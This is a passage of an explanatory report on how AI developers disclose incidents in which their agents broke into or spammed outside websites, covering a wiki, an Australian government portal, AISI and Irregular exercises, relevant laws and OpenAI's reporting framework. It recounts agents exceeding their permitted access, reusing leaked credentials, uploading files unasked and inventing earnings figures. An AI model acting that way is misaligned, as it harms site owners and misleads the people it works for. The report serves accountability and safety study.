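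The visits in June suggest that someone at OpenAI knew of the wiki by then, but don't show how much that person understood or whom they told. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague in Congress, Greg Casar, had also written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June and reached public and non-public files. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026) reports that Albanese called the delayed notification unacceptable and that a task force was investigating. 凤凰网's *澳大利亚总理：OpenAI智能体6月入侵澳政府网站，系已知首例* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story, reports that the website was a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia and that officials did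 not believe at that stage that the agent had seen personal information.

Other accounts describe the target differently. The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* calls it the Department of Health's website. Cable and colleagues thought the case probably overlapped with attempts they had found against a third body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A notice giving the exact web address and time would settle such questions for the agencies involved.

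Sometimes a third organisation runs the agent. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during an exercise. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) explains that the exercise's invented target shared its name with a real domain and that a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. The models also found and used credentials for the site. OpenAI says the affected third parties have been notified, but does not say when either the break-in or the notification happened, so it is unclear how long the website's owner went without being told.

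The same post describes a faster case. On 25 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a hacking test and deliberately gave the agents internet access. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but nobody had told them how they could use the internet. On 28 July, AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They found 19 unsanctioned events, of which two involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved another company's model. In one event, OpenAI's model reused an access token that the other company's agent had left in public, so a notice from either developer alone would have covered only part of what happened.

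The table adds the attempted attack on the US Department of Education's civil-rights site, which Cable and colleagues reported to the department themselves.

| Incident | First to notice anything | Who told whom | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | The police's spam filter, which did not identify an agent | Anthropic told the police on 7 October | 81 days after the tip |
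| DseWiki, from May | The moderator, who saw spam | Reuters told the public on 4 September; OpenAI then confirmed it | 75 days after addresses related to OpenAI visited |
| Australian government website, June | Unclear | Albanese told the public on 23 September | About three months after the agent got in |
| Irregular's exercise, date not given | Unclear | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | Unknown; OpenAI told the public 6 days after hearing of it |
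| AISI's test, from 25 July | AISI, on 28 July | AISI told OpenAI on 3 August | 6 days after detection |
| US Department of Education, 17 June | Outside researchers | The researchers told the department on 25 September | 100 days after the attempt |

AISI was quick partly because it ran the agents, knew their instructions and was watching the network. The slow cases all involved strangers. The delays can't be treated as typical, because these are only the incidents that became public, and delays can't be measured for incidents that nobody has noticed.

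### Why existing reporting channels fit badly

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual way to report a software flaw, the finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. This would suit the flaw in the library's booking page, but the library's complaint to the developer is about what an agent did, and there may be no single faulty line of code to repair. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy*, which covers flaws in the company's own products, sets a target of replying within three business days. It excludes problems with model behaviour, such as jailbreaks, and directs them to other channels.

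The method also assumes that the finder has done no harm. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software. OpenAI may publish details in some circumstances, such as when there is credible evidence that someone is exploiting the flaw or when the owner can't be reached. If one of OpenAI's own agents has exploited the flaw, the owner needs to know what the agent took and whether it can get back in, as well as what the flaw is.

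A network's abuse desk handles complaints about traffic from that network's addresses. It can suspend a customer for sending spam without knowing whether the customer meant to. DseWiki's moderator could have complained to Microsoft, since nearly all the suspect edits came from Microsoft's cloud. But an abuse desk can't read the customer's transcripts, and it often doesn't tell the complainant the result. If the agent used a relay, such as a public web archive, a successful complaint might shut down the archive and leave the agent running.

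Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) help organisations deal with intrusions and pass warnings between them. The US government funded the first in 1988, after the Morris worm. A CERT already knows how to reach many potential victims, and owners are more likely to believe a warning from it than one from an unfamiliar company. But its procedures are mostly designed for hostile intruders, who won't supply a log of the attack. Most CERTs can't force a developer to search its transcripts, and they may give a small wiki low priority.

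Of these channels, a CERT would probably be the easiest to adapt. The library could send it the time, the page address and the odd remark about Thursday, and the CERT could ask every large developer to search its transcripts for them, so the library wouldn't have to guess whose agent it was. The developers would need to agree in advance to search and to reply even when they found nothing. The scheme would still miss downloaded models whose users keep the only transcripts.

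### What the law requires

None of the four most relevant sets of rules places a general duty on a developer whose agent has broken into a website to tell the site's owner.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Does the victim hear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No duty to tell it |
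| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that signed it, to the same authorities | 2 to 15 days after the company becomes aware, depending on the harm | No duty to tell it |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most heavily trained models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No duty to tell it |
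| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the personal data, to its regulator | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The victim is normally the one that must report |

News reports sometimes confuse the two European rules. Nolan attributes reporting deadlines of 15 days, or two days for the worst cases, to Article 55, but Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* correctly attributes the deadlines to the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. The code's deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

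The definitions leave out many of the incidents in this section. Under the AI Act, a serious incident involves harm such as a death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A wiki full of unwanted posts probably does not qualify. The European Commission still confirmed that it had received a report about DseWiki from OpenAI, but did not give the date. A regulator can therefore know about an incident while the person cleaning it up still thinks it is spam.

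SB 53 is narrower. Most of its "critical safety incidents" require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like those at DseWiki.

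The GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when an organisation learns of a breach, so an organisation that doesn't notice an intruder doesn't have to report it. A developer's notice may start the 72 hours, and the victim will then immediately need to know when the intrusion happened and which data was involved.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

After the DseWiki story broke, OpenAI promised to publish a framework for disclosing such incidents within weeks. It released the voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September, twelve days after the Reuters report.

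Any OpenAI employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review, and can appeal to senior leaders if the teams decide against disclosure (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI aims to publish cases within six business days if they are ready and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which will generally include complex cases involving third parties, take longer, and Fried and Sabin report no fixed limit for them.

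Those are the cases that someone outside the company most needs to know about. The deadlines also apply only to publication, not to telling the victim. OpenAI could warn the library privately on the first day and still publish its report months later. A deadline for the private warning would help receiving parties more than a faster blog post would.

OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one, a model searched public code repositories for exposed access keys and tried to use disposable email accounts, then invented earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones. In others, models uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user. OpenAI says it observed the six behaviours within the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October. If both are right, the October incident went unnoticed for at least four months. None of the six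 concerned the Australian portal, which Albanese announced a week later.

### Reasons for delay

OpenAI said it stayed silent about DseWiki mainly because it had seen the activity as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, and not as a security incident. It argued that neither the company nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web accepts the distinction, since the attack on Hugging Face had security consequences for another company, while the wiki looked to OpenAI like a research finding. But it points out that the code OpenAI signed is a reporting standard. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the researchers' report on the wiki, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the case immediately. The moderator's situation supports Larsen's view, because a person was deleting the agents' posts every evening, however OpenAI classified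 the activity internally.

A continuing investigation is a better reason for delay, because an early notice may name the wrong victim or understate the damage. But it justifies an incomplete notice more than it justifies waiting. A developer that has confirmed one address and one time can send those and promise the rest later, and OpenAI's framework allows for an initial public notice before an investigation ends. Outsiders also take longer to trust an investigation that the developer controls. David Krueger, who researches AI safety at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that outside investigators depend on the company for access and have to weigh how hard they can push without losing that access.

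Developers may also delay or limit publication to protect the victims. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and because the organisations had asked it to. That is a good reason to leave names out of a public report, particularly before a flaw has been repaired, but it doesn't apply to a private notice. Operators of other websites that Claude may have visited also can't tell from such a report whether to check their own logs. Anthropic could give them something to search for, such as the dates of the activity and the addresses its agents used, without naming the victims.
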